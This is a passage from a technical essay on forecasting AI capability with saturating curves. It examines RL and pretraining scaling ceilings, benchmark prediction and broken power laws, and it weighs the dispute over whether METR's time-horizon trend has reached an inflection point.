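Some training recipes become unstable before they reach a plateau. The team's starting method did so after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. A saturating curve can only rise and flatten, so fitting one to the stable part of such a run gives a ceiling that the run will not reach.

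The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Performance on AIME 2024, a separate mathematics competition, rose with compute too, but small-batch runs stopped improving on outside tests while they were still improving on the held-out problems. A ceiling fitted to one kind of problem therefore does not reliably predict the ceiling for another.

### Later tests of the curve

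Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the formula outside the setting it was developed for. They trained the open model Qwen3-14B twice, once on mathematics problems and once on mathematics and programming, and scored it on five benchmarks, some of which tested skills the training did not cover. They fitted the curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. They compared the sigmoid with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which adds the same number of points with each doubling of compute and has no ceiling.

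Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects flattened on most benchmarks, as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also proved that both formulas approximate the true curve over a limited range of compute, in a simplified model where training makes an AI choose valid solution strategies more often. Either formula should therefore fit well over such a range, so a good fit there isn't evidence that the formula holds beyond it.

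The fitted ceilings varied a good deal. For the model trained on both subjects, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. The model scored 36.7% at step 200, so the first fit leaves about 12 points to gain and the second about one. For the mathematics-only model, the fitted ceiling on another benchmark was 100%, the highest value the procedure allowed. Cheng and colleagues write that such values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

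*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports the same difficulty. Its runs were too short to determine the ceiling, so it used the straight line and limited its conclusions to the range before saturation. The estimate can be steady when a run goes far enough. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applied the ScaleRL formula to a system that learns to prove theorems, and the estimated ceiling moved by only 1.1% when the researchers left out up to the last 30% of the data or a random half of the points. They still treated the estimate as a supplement to long runs, since nobody can observe the true ceiling.

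Reinforcement learning outside language models may not follow a simple scaling law. In Craftax, a survival game used to test learning agents, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best result for a given amount of compute did not follow one power law throughout training, even though the individual fits were accurate. The study argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments, partly because an agent's training data change as its behaviour changes.

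### Data as a second input

In the ScaleRL runs, more compute meant more passes through the same problems, so performance may have levelled off partly because there were so few problems. Khatri and colleagues left the effect of the amount of training data to future work. Researchers have studied that effect mostly for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

A learning curve plots error against the number of training examples. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) credit Cortes and colleagues with the first fit to a learning curve for multilayer neural networks, in 1994. Cortes and colleagues used a power law plus a constant, a form with diminishing returns that researchers now also use for training loss.

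If the stock of data is fixed, loss levels off at a higher value as compute grows. The loss formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted has one term that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks with data. With 1.4 trillion tokens and unlimited model size, the first term falls to zero but the second stays at about 0.07. The loss therefore levels off near 1.89, instead of the 1.82 it would approach if data were also unlimited. Increasing both model size and data tenfold brings the loss to about the same level. A forecaster who saw only loss plotted against compute could mistake this shortage of data for a limit of the technology.

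Developers can train on the same text more than once. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues measured what the repeats are worth. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) recounts, about four passes through the data were almost as good as fresh text, useful gains continued to about 16 passes, and they ended at about 40. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains the formula behind these results, in which the value of each repeat decays exponentially. With $U$ unique tokens and $r$ repeats after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

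$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + r^{*}\left(1 - e^{-r/r^{*}}\right)\right]$$

The constant $r^{*}$ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. This is another saturating curve, with a ceiling of $1 + r^{*}$ times the unique data. Setting $r^{*}$ to 15 for illustration gives:

| Passes through the data | Effective data (unique data = 1) | Value compared with fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
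| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% |
| No limit | 16.0 | – |

In the earlier example, sixteen times the effective data would lower the floor from 1.89 to just under 1.85. Repetition would then reverse more than half of the rise in the floor caused by the data shortage, but only if the formula holds for many passes.

Repeating data too many times can make a model worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens. The loss fell at first and then rose as the models overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training text that don't carry over to new text. That contradicts a formula in which extra passes are at worst useless. Muennighoff and colleagues had acknowledged the discrepancy and left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit.

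*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the standard loss formula, which includes the number of examples a model has seen but not how many of them were different. The formula also cannot represent overfitting, and its predicted loss rises without limit as the data shrink towards zero, whereas a real model with no useful data would do no worse than an uninformed guess. Bryant's replacement can represent overfitting, and its predicted loss levels off at the loss of an uninformed guess at one end and at the floor at the other. When he refitted it to five published sets of language-model results and predicted runs with more compute and data, it had the lowest error on all five.

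The data-limited floor also depends on the training recipe. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) covers the case where unique data are fixed and compute is unlimited. Developers can then spend extra compute on more passes, a larger model or different regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting). *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a single law that covers both cases and distinguishes training limited by compute, by data and by model size. It is useful for forecasters to record unique data and passes separately, because a graph of performance against compute alone mixes the three limits.

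### From compute to benchmark scores

Pretraining loss is the quantity researchers predict best. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to low-compute training runs and used them to predict the loss of 112 higher-compute runs. The best formula had an average error of about 0.6%, almost four times smaller than that of the standard formula, which has separate terms for model size and data. Even small errors can matter, because 2.3% of a loss of 1.97 is 0.045, more than half the improvement from a hundredfold increase in compute in the earlier example.

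Forecasters of automated research care more about what a model can do than about its loss, but benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss. On many benchmarks, small models score no better than chance, so their results give little indication of the scale at which scores will start to rise. Scores also have a maximum, so forecasters turned to sigmoids. David Owen's 2024 paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* examined sigmoid fits of scores against compute, pooling public models from different developers. Pooling gives more data points, but developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

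Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, related compute to benchmark scores through a measure of general capability. Across 77 models from 21 families, three weighted combinations of eight benchmarks captured about 97% of the differences between models. Within each family, the main combination rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. A sigmoid then linked these combinations to the score on a harder task.

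Ruan and colleagues fitted the sigmoids to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On several tasks where other researchers had described abilities as appearing suddenly at a certain scale, the fits showed a smooth rise and predicted it well, much better than compute alone did. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the predictions for those tasks held up for models released later, such as the largest Llama 3.1. This is stronger evidence than a fit to past results, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to match the new scores. It supports the timing of the rise more than the height of the plateau, since the fitting procedure restricted the ceiling to between 80% and 100%.

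### Broken power laws

Some graphs bend in ways that neither a sigmoid nor a plain power law can follow. Performance may stay flat for a long time and then improve, or get worse for a while before it improves again. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula made of several power laws joined smoothly. With one join, or break, it is

$$y = a + b\,C^{-c_0}\left(1 + (C/d)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

where $y$ is a measure such as the error rate and $a$ is its limit. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the part above the limit falls with slope $c_0$ before the break and $c_0 + c_1$ after it. The break lies at compute $d$, and $f$ sets how gradual it is. Further breaks add further factors of the same kind.

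Caballero and colleagues tested how well five formulas predicted results at larger scales. Their own formula was the most accurate on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. They also point out that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so it has to be judged by its predictions rather than by how closely it matches the data it was fitted to.

The formula also shows why a break is so hard to predict. With $c_1 = 0.3$ and $f = 0.2$, the break is fairly sharp. At half the compute of the break ($d/2$), the last factor in the formula reduces the removable part of the error by only 0.2%. At ten times the compute of the break ($10d$), it cuts that part in half. Data that end at $d/2$ therefore contain almost no sign of the later improvement.

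Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, set the broken power law, with its six constants, against a much simpler formula with two. If $Q$ is accuracy after correcting for lucky guesses,

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

with $A$ here a constant and not a ceiling. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. A model with 50% accuracy then rises to 71%, 84% and 92% over three such increases. The formula is a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100% and the logarithm of compute in place of time.

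The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks at up to 6.7 times the compute used for the fit. The simple formula missed by 2.0 percentage points on average and the broken power law by 2.5, though each was more accurate on six benchmarks. The simple formula's largest miss was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting the score directly also worked better than predicting the loss and converting it into a score, because the second method adds the errors of both steps.

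### How often the predictions fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

Small experimental choices could change the results. On a question-answering test, one training corpus looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on code. A common-sense test gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

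Lourie and colleagues' 39% is the share of tasks whose score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted sudden, sigmoid-like rises as failures because such curves are hard to extrapolate, so the figure doesn't measure how often sigmoids succeed. It also depends on the 46 tasks they studied. But a forecaster usually doesn't know in advance whether a new benchmark will be predictable, so the result is still a good reason not to assume that it will be.

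Differences in experimental control explain much of the disagreement with Krajewski and colleagues. The Apple team used one family of models and kept the data mixture and the ratio of data to model size fixed for its main tests. It also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, reports that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even when model size and design change. With such control, it is possible to extrapolate somewhat further than the Apple team did. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) trained a model with eight times as much compute as the largest run in its fit, and both the loss and a combined benchmark score matched the predicted curves.

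Accuracy also depends on how far the curve is extrapolated. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) repeatedly hid the results of the models trained with more compute and used the rest to try to predict the performance of the model trained with the most. On the benchmark it tested, the forecasts were useful when the data came within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. When all the data came from further below the target, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

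*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to get more information out of small models. It gives models hints on the benchmark questions, so that even those that would otherwise score zero get some right. It then fits one sigmoid with a floor to the results from all compute amounts and hint levels, and uses it to predict how the largest models will do without hints. This addresses the flat bottom of the curve, but the top remains as uncertain as before if none of the models is near it.

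Public models can be used to test whether a curve fitted to one generation still holds for the next. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for thousands of public models on six benchmarks. They fitted a sigmoid to the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute, then checked whether about 2% of models released in the following months exceeded the curve. On four of the benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of that target. They compared only models within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the result is evidence that the curve is stable over a few months, but not that it extends to larger models.

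Zhang and colleagues estimated that the upper edge of scores on difficult mathematics problems for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% for the earliest models in their data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the same estimate rose from 15% to 52%. A sigmoid fitted to the early mathematics scores against compute alone would have predicted the rise at far larger models, because it would not have accounted for later improvements in training methods.

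## Judging whether the data show a ceiling: the dispute over METR's time horizons

A team can test the ceiling fitted to a training run by continuing the run, but forecasters who fit a curve to the time horizons of successive leading models have to wait for the next release. They disagree about whether growth in time horizons has begun to slow, and the mathematics of the logistic curve limits how early anyone could settle the question.

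### How far a logistic falls below an exponential

Long before its inflection point, a logistic curve with ceiling $K$ and steepness $k$ is almost the same as the exponential

$$E(t) = K\,e^{k(t - t_m)}$$

Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives

$$\frac{y(t)}{E(t)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(t - t_m)}} = 1 - \frac{y(t)}{K}$$

So a curve that has reached a share $p$ of its ceiling lies below its own early exponential by exactly the fraction $p$. It also runs late, reaching each level $\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$ doubling times after the exponential did:

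| Share of ceiling reached | Horizon when the exponential gives 10 hours | Delay in doubling times | Delay at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 hours | 0.15 | 20 days |
| 25% | 7.5 hours | 0.42 | 54 days |
| 50% | 5 hours | 1 | 131 days |
| 75% | 2.5 hours | 2 | 262 days |
| 90% | 1 hour | 3.3 | 435 days |

At a tenth of the ceiling the shortfall is 10%. At the inflection point it is a factor of two, or one doubling time.

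The error in a single model's time horizon is about as large as that. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The interval runs from 0.9 doublings below the estimate to 1.2 above it, so one measurement could barely show that a curve had reached its inflection point, and it would almost certainly miss the slowdown in a curve at a quarter of its ceiling. The estimates also depend on the testing software. When METR ran the same tasks on a new system, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and that of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, has stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

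A trend through many models is more reliable than any one of its points, because a systematic error in the task lengths hardly changes the growth rate. But even with many models, forecasters have to estimate the early exponential from the same data they use to look for a slowdown. A slowdown makes the fitted line less steep, which hides part of the slowdown.

In a hypothetical series of eleven models, released one early doubling time apart and measured without error, horizons follow a logistic curve and the last model sits exactly at the inflection point. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons has an $R^2$ of 0.996. The last model is only 24% below this fitted trend, although it is 50% below the continuation of the early exponential growth. According to Ge and colleagues, METR's exponential has an $R^2$ of 0.98, which is too weak a test to rule out a curve that has already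 reached its inflection point.

The ceiling itself is harder still to estimate. Rearranging the formula above gives

$$K = \frac{y}{1 - y/E}$$

so the estimate comes from dividing by the shortfall, which is small and uncertain for most of the curve's rise. Suppose that earlier models had led forecasters to expect a horizon of 427 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The measured 320 minutes would be a shortfall of 25% and would imply a ceiling of 21 hours. If the true horizon were at the bottom of METR's interval, the ceiling would be under 5 hours. If it were anywhere above 427 minutes, which is well inside the interval, there would be no sign of a ceiling at all.

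Two doubling times after the inflection point, or less than nine months at 131 days per doubling, the exponential is five times as high as the logistic. That gap is larger than the error in a typical measurement. Researchers can therefore use the next year's models to test a claim that growth has already passed its inflection point.

### METR's trend and its doubling times

Release dates play no part in estimating a time horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so METR's method does not build exponential growth into the results. METR's estimates of the doubling time, in days, depend on where the plot begins and on which tasks the models attempted:

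| Models released | Original suite | January 2026 suite | Growth per year at the newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

The brackets give confidence intervals. In the first row, METR kept its old estimates for the models released before 2023.

METR's doubling times get shorter as the window narrows to recent models, whereas a logistic curve's should get longer. The logistic growth rate is $k(1-p)$, so the doubling time is a third longer at a quarter of the ceiling than at the start, and twice as long at the inflection point. Nothing in METR's figures points to a slowdown, but the evidence for acceleration is weaker than the table suggests, because the windows overlap, the last one contains few models, and METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to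 the choice of tasks.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to the trend. The first is that a logistic fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing. This is too strong, since a logistic with a high enough ceiling is practically an exponential and can't fit much worse than one. The second is that when a logistic is fitted to the left side alone, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes". This is right, as derived above. The data can be enough to show that a nearby ceiling isn't needed to explain them, but they can't rule out a ceiling further off.

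### The case for a sigmoid

Ge and colleagues attribute to METR the bolder argument that its own sigmoid fits put the inflection point far in the future and so ruled out a plateau soon. They aimed to show that the same data allow a different answer. Their preprint, dated 9 February 2026, used the 15 models that led the field when they were released, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They chose the sigmoid with the smallest squared error in the horizon itself, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

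That date also gives a rough estimate of the ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. Half the ceiling was therefore a little under two hours, so the full ceiling was about four hours.

Ge and colleagues accept that data alone cannot rule out either shape, and they offer a reason beyond this fit to expect a plateau. In their account, developers first improved language models by making them larger and training them on more data, until this became too expensive and progress in these base models slowed. From September 2024, OpenAI and others released models trained to reason through a problem in steps before answering. This second technology improved quickly, as new technologies often do, and kept the overall trend going.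 They argue that growth would end without a third technology of the same importance.

Their model multiplies the two contributions:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon of a model released on date $d$, $b$ is the capability of the base model and $r$ is that of reasoning, which counts only for models trained to use it. Both $b$ and $r$ are sigmoids, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the terms because reasoning adds little to a weak base model and much to a strong one. The fit dated the inflection point of the base models to 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning to 6 June 2026. Its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattened while METR's curve kept rising.

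They also proved a theorem about what happens when several sigmoids multiply. Take $n$ of them with their inflection points a distance $\alpha$ apart:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

Up to time zero, which is before the first inflection point, $f$ grows in proportion to $e^{nx}$. Between the first inflection point and the last it follows approximately

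$$f(x) \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(n - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^{2}\right)$$

and after the last it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. So the product goes on rising steeply long after its first components have flattened, and an observer could take the whole rise for one exponential.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each sigmoid contributes a rate of about 1 before its inflection point and about 0 well after it. With three sigmoids spaced far enough apart, the total rate is about 3 at first, then 2, then 1, and finally close to 0. The doubling time is therefore 1.5 times its original length after the first inflection point and three times after the second. The theorem describes growth that slows in stages, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge when they write that the base of the exponential decays. It doesn't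 explain a steady doubling time, much less the shortening one that METR measured.

The model Ge and colleagues fitted to the data is more flexible than the one in the theorem, because of the 1 in the brackets. Until reasoning becomes useful, the bracketed term stays near 1 and adds no growth, so a new technology can speed up the trend when it arrives. Suppose that each new technology eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten, and that one arrives every 18 months. Horizons then double every 5.4 months on average for as long as new technologies keep arriving, even though the gains from each one level off. This is a better argument than the theorem for treating METR's exponential with caution. The exponential would be real, but it would continue only if researchers kept making new discoveries, and a curve fitted to past horizons could not show whether they will. Ge and colleagues reach the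 same conclusion and leave the question to people who know the field.

The idea of a separate reasoning wave had some independent support. A commenter on the essay *METR Time Horizons* observed that horizons at the 80% success level seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rose rapidly as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to roughly their earlier slope after o3. Horizons at the 50% level showed no such clear slowdown, though another commenter suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures. Neither graph included enough recent models to show which pattern was right.

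### Why the sigmoid's smaller error proves little

The errors of the two curves are the figures that most favour the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.37 for their single sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential. The units are evidently minutes squared, since the longest horizon in the data is about three hours. The square roots of these errors give a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

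The comparison is unfair, as they concede, because METR did not choose its exponential to have a small error in minutes. It minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon, which measures misses in proportion. The two criteria give very different importance to the same models. This is what a 20% overestimate costs under each:

| Model | Measured horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
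|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 125 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 762 | 0.07 |

When the fit is measured in minutes, GPT-5 counts about 650 times as much as GPT-4. The resulting curve mostly describes the last half-dozen models, whose horizons did rise roughly linearly in 2025. METR's criterion gives all the models equal weight, so its line also had to pass close to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

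Fitting an exponential to minimise error in minutes, as the sigmoid was, reduces its mean squared error on the same 15 horizons from 340 to about 75. Most of the sigmoid's apparent advantage therefore came from fitting the two curves on different scales. The sigmoid still fits better, but it has three parameters to the exponential's two, and an extra parameter helps a good deal when so few points influence the fit.

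Another of their results supports the same conclusion. When they replaced the sigmoids in their two-part model with exponentials, its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's plain exponential. But that version can reproduce a plain exponential by setting the contribution of reasoning to zero, so its shape can't be the reason it did worse. The two-part models were fitted to the agents' successes and failures on individual tasks, which also does not minimize the error in minutes. Their sigmoid version had an error of 204 and a flexible spline 512, and these numbers reflect the fitting method as well as the shape of the curve.

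Ge and colleagues also measured all the errors in-sample, on the same models they had used to fit the curves. They call this unavoidable with so little data and ask for a comparison against later models to decide which curve forecast better.

### What later models did

On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint appeared, METR had added a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, to its chart. The model's horizon on the original task suite was 289 minutes, about a fifth above the sigmoid's ceiling of four hours. This did not settle the question, because the confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

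The later estimates come from METR's enlarged suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage puts it at about six hours. That is half of February's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, but still just inside that estimate's confidence interval. May's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, was clearly above the adjusted ceiling.

The two-part model lasted longer. A component at its inflection point has reached half its final value, so reasoning could at most double the horizon after June 2026, while the base models had little left to add. If the horizon grew at METR's long-run rate from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes, it would reach just under six hours in June 2026. The model's ceiling was therefore at most about 12 hours on the original suite, or about 19 hours after the same 55% adjustment.

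The next table sets these limits beside projections for late November 2026 at each of METR's doubling times, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes a year earlier:

| Projection | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid, adjusted to the newer suite | below 6 hours |
| Two-part model, adjusted to the newer suite | below 19 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 19 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 37 hours |
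| Doubling every 89 days | 92 hours |

Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found capabilities on checkable tasks still improving exponentially. The newest models can finish tasks as long as a working week, or about 40 hours. Benjamin Todd converted Anthropic's internal capability index into time horizons and got 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models.

The 131-day doubling time comes closest to these figures. The agreement warrants caution because METR mostly estimated the lengths of the new tasks in the November suite, and the title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Despite this uncertainty, a plateau at six or nineteen hours would have been visible.

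These results refute the claim that time horizons passed their inflection point in June 2025. They also count strongly against the plateau that the two-part model predicted for the second half of 2026. The paper had meanwhile gone to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as a position paper with a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It argues in its abstract that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", and this short-term claim has held up worst. METR's original trend, a doubling every 196 days, was also badly off, but it was too low, giving about half the horizon that the newest models appear to have.

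The more modest claims of Ge and colleagues still hold. A close exponential fit is no evidence that growth will continue, and the trend may well be a succession of technologies that each level off. Reasoning may have passed its inflection point in 2026 and another source of growth replaced it, such as longer training on realistic tasks or AI help with research. A chart of overall horizons can't separate these contributions. This possibility also makes the two-part model hard to refute as an explanation, since any continued growth can be attributed to a new breakthrough. Ge and colleagues could make a testable forecast with it only because they fixed the number of components at two.

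Growth on METR's tasks also doesn't establish growth in every ability that matters for research. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Without earlier scores for comparison, these results show a weakness but can't show whether performance has reached a ceiling.

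Ramez Naam makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI at work. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times longer. A constant gap of that size would only delay the trend by about five doublings. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap widened between June and October 2026, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation. Five months of data are too few to establish a trend, and they show slower growth rather than a plateau. But the argument would apply even if METR's curve never slowed, which makes it a more serious problem for forecasts of automated research than the June 2025 inflection point was.

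### Testing a fitted ceiling

A first check on a ceiling found in data like these is to fit the curve twice, once to the horizons and once to their logarithms. If the two fits put the inflection point years apart, the data don't establish when it occurs. The sigmoid with a four-hour ceiling fits the models of 2025 closely, but it gives GPT-4 a horizon of half a minute or less, against a measured 5.4 minutes. In minutes, that error hardly affects the total. On the logarithmic scale it is more than three doublings, as large as the error from putting GPT-5's horizon at about 20 hours. But a fit to the logarithms weights a model from 2019 as heavily as the newest one, so it can be slow to register a recent change of pace, as METR's 196-day trend was.

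A second check is to fit the curve without the most recent models and see how well it predicts them. Leaving out a random selection instead would test only whether the curve can fill gaps between points, which almost any smooth curve can do. The forecaster should run the same test with an exponential, because a result that both curves predict equally well doesn't help choose between them. On the date Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the sigmoid and METR's trend gave fairly similar horizons, and the measured horizon was higher than both.

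A plot of fitting error against ceiling is also useful because it shows the range of ceilings that the data allow, not only the best estimate. Each point comes from fixing the ceiling at one value and fitting the steepness and inflection point, with ceilings running from just above the highest observation upwards. For the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used, with errors in minutes, the error is lowest at a ceiling of about four hours and roughly two and a half times as high with no ceiling, which looks like clear evidence for a ceiling.

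The fit no longer singles out a ceiling once Claude Opus 4.5 is added as the 16th model. Every ceiling from about ten hours upwards then comes within 5% of the smallest error, and so does a plain exponential. This happens because two models released within a week of each other in November 2025 had horizons of 173 and 289 minutes. No smooth curve can pass through both, and the earlier ceiling depended on treating the lower one as typical. A forecaster should be suspicious of any ceiling that one more observation can remove, and can check for this in advance by moving the last few points up and down within their confidence intervals and refitting.

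The most demanding test is a forecast published before the outcome. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her prediction of 14 January 2026 that the longest measured horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because growth might have sped up. By March, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she considered the forecast much too conservative, although she did not take the exact figure literally. The working-week tasks reported in November are near the upper end of her range. Because she gave a range, readers can see that the outcome was surprising but not far outside what she had allowed for.

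A forecast can help decide between rival curves only if their predictions for the forecast date differ by more than the measurement error. A dated forecast can look precise even when the curves are too close to tell apart.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months and predicted a return to 7 months during 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time had lengthened evenly from 3.5 to 7 months over 2026, horizons would have grown 5.2-fold that year, compared with 10.8-fold without any slowdown. That factor-of-two difference is about the error in one model's horizon, so telling the two paths apart would take several well-measured models or another year. Ge and colleagues' forecast was easier to test, because a curve that stops rising falls behind an exponential by another factor of two with each doubling time.

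## When the ceiling moves: how saturation forecasts fail

A saturating curve can fit its data closely, have the right ceiling and still give a badly wrong forecast. In 1939 a propeller plane set an airspeed record of 755 km/h. Propellers were near their limit, and fifty years later the fastest propeller plane reached only about 850 km/h. An S-curve with a ceiling of 850 km/h would have been correct for propeller planes but far too low for the overall airspeed record, which jets had raised to about 3,530 km/h by 1976.

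A ceiling can also rise without a new invention, because it usually depends on inputs that the forecaster has treated as fixed. With 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, a language model's loss levels off at about 1.89 as the model grows, but more text lowers that limit. Changing the test can also make a forecast obsolete. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% for the same model, so ceilings fitted to the old figures no longer applied.

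### Successive S-curves

Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as one long rise made up of three or four S-curves, one for each generation of engine. An invented example shows how this looks to someone who sees only the record. An old engine has a ceiling of 4 and reaches half of it in year 10, while a new engine has a ceiling of 16 and reaches half of that in year 20. Each improves by about 80% a year early on.

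| Year | Old engine | New engine | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

Between years 15 and 18 the record rises by only 4%. A curve fitted in year 18 would put the ceiling at 4 with hardly any error, two years before the record doubles. The new engine had been improving all along, but it doesn't appear on a graph of records until it sets one.

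The forecaster therefore has to predict whether another curve will begin, when it will overtake the present one and how high it will go. The most useful evidence often comes from technologies that are still inferior but improving quickly. In year 15 the new engine has only a fifth of the record speed, but a forecaster who measured its growth could predict the crossing to within a year. Similarly, the ScaleRL recipe with longer outputs was behind early in training but had the higher ceiling.

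AI researchers have sometimes predicted the next growth curve before it began. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, written in 2025 for Google DeepMind, recounts that before late 2024, letting a model compute for longer on each question was an inefficient way to improve its answers. Many researchers had predicted that this would have to change, and reinforcement learning then made the extra computing far more effective. Earlier models' scores would not have shown when this change would happen.

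Some abilities have no earlier curve to extend. Epoch AI gave proving a substantive new theorem as an example of a task on which AI had not yet improved much with scale. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

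### Solar power, birth rates and benchmarks

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, has repeatedly projected that solar power was about to stop accelerating. According to Energy Bulletin, the agency expected in 2000 that the world would have 18 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2020. The world actually had about 700 gigawatts.

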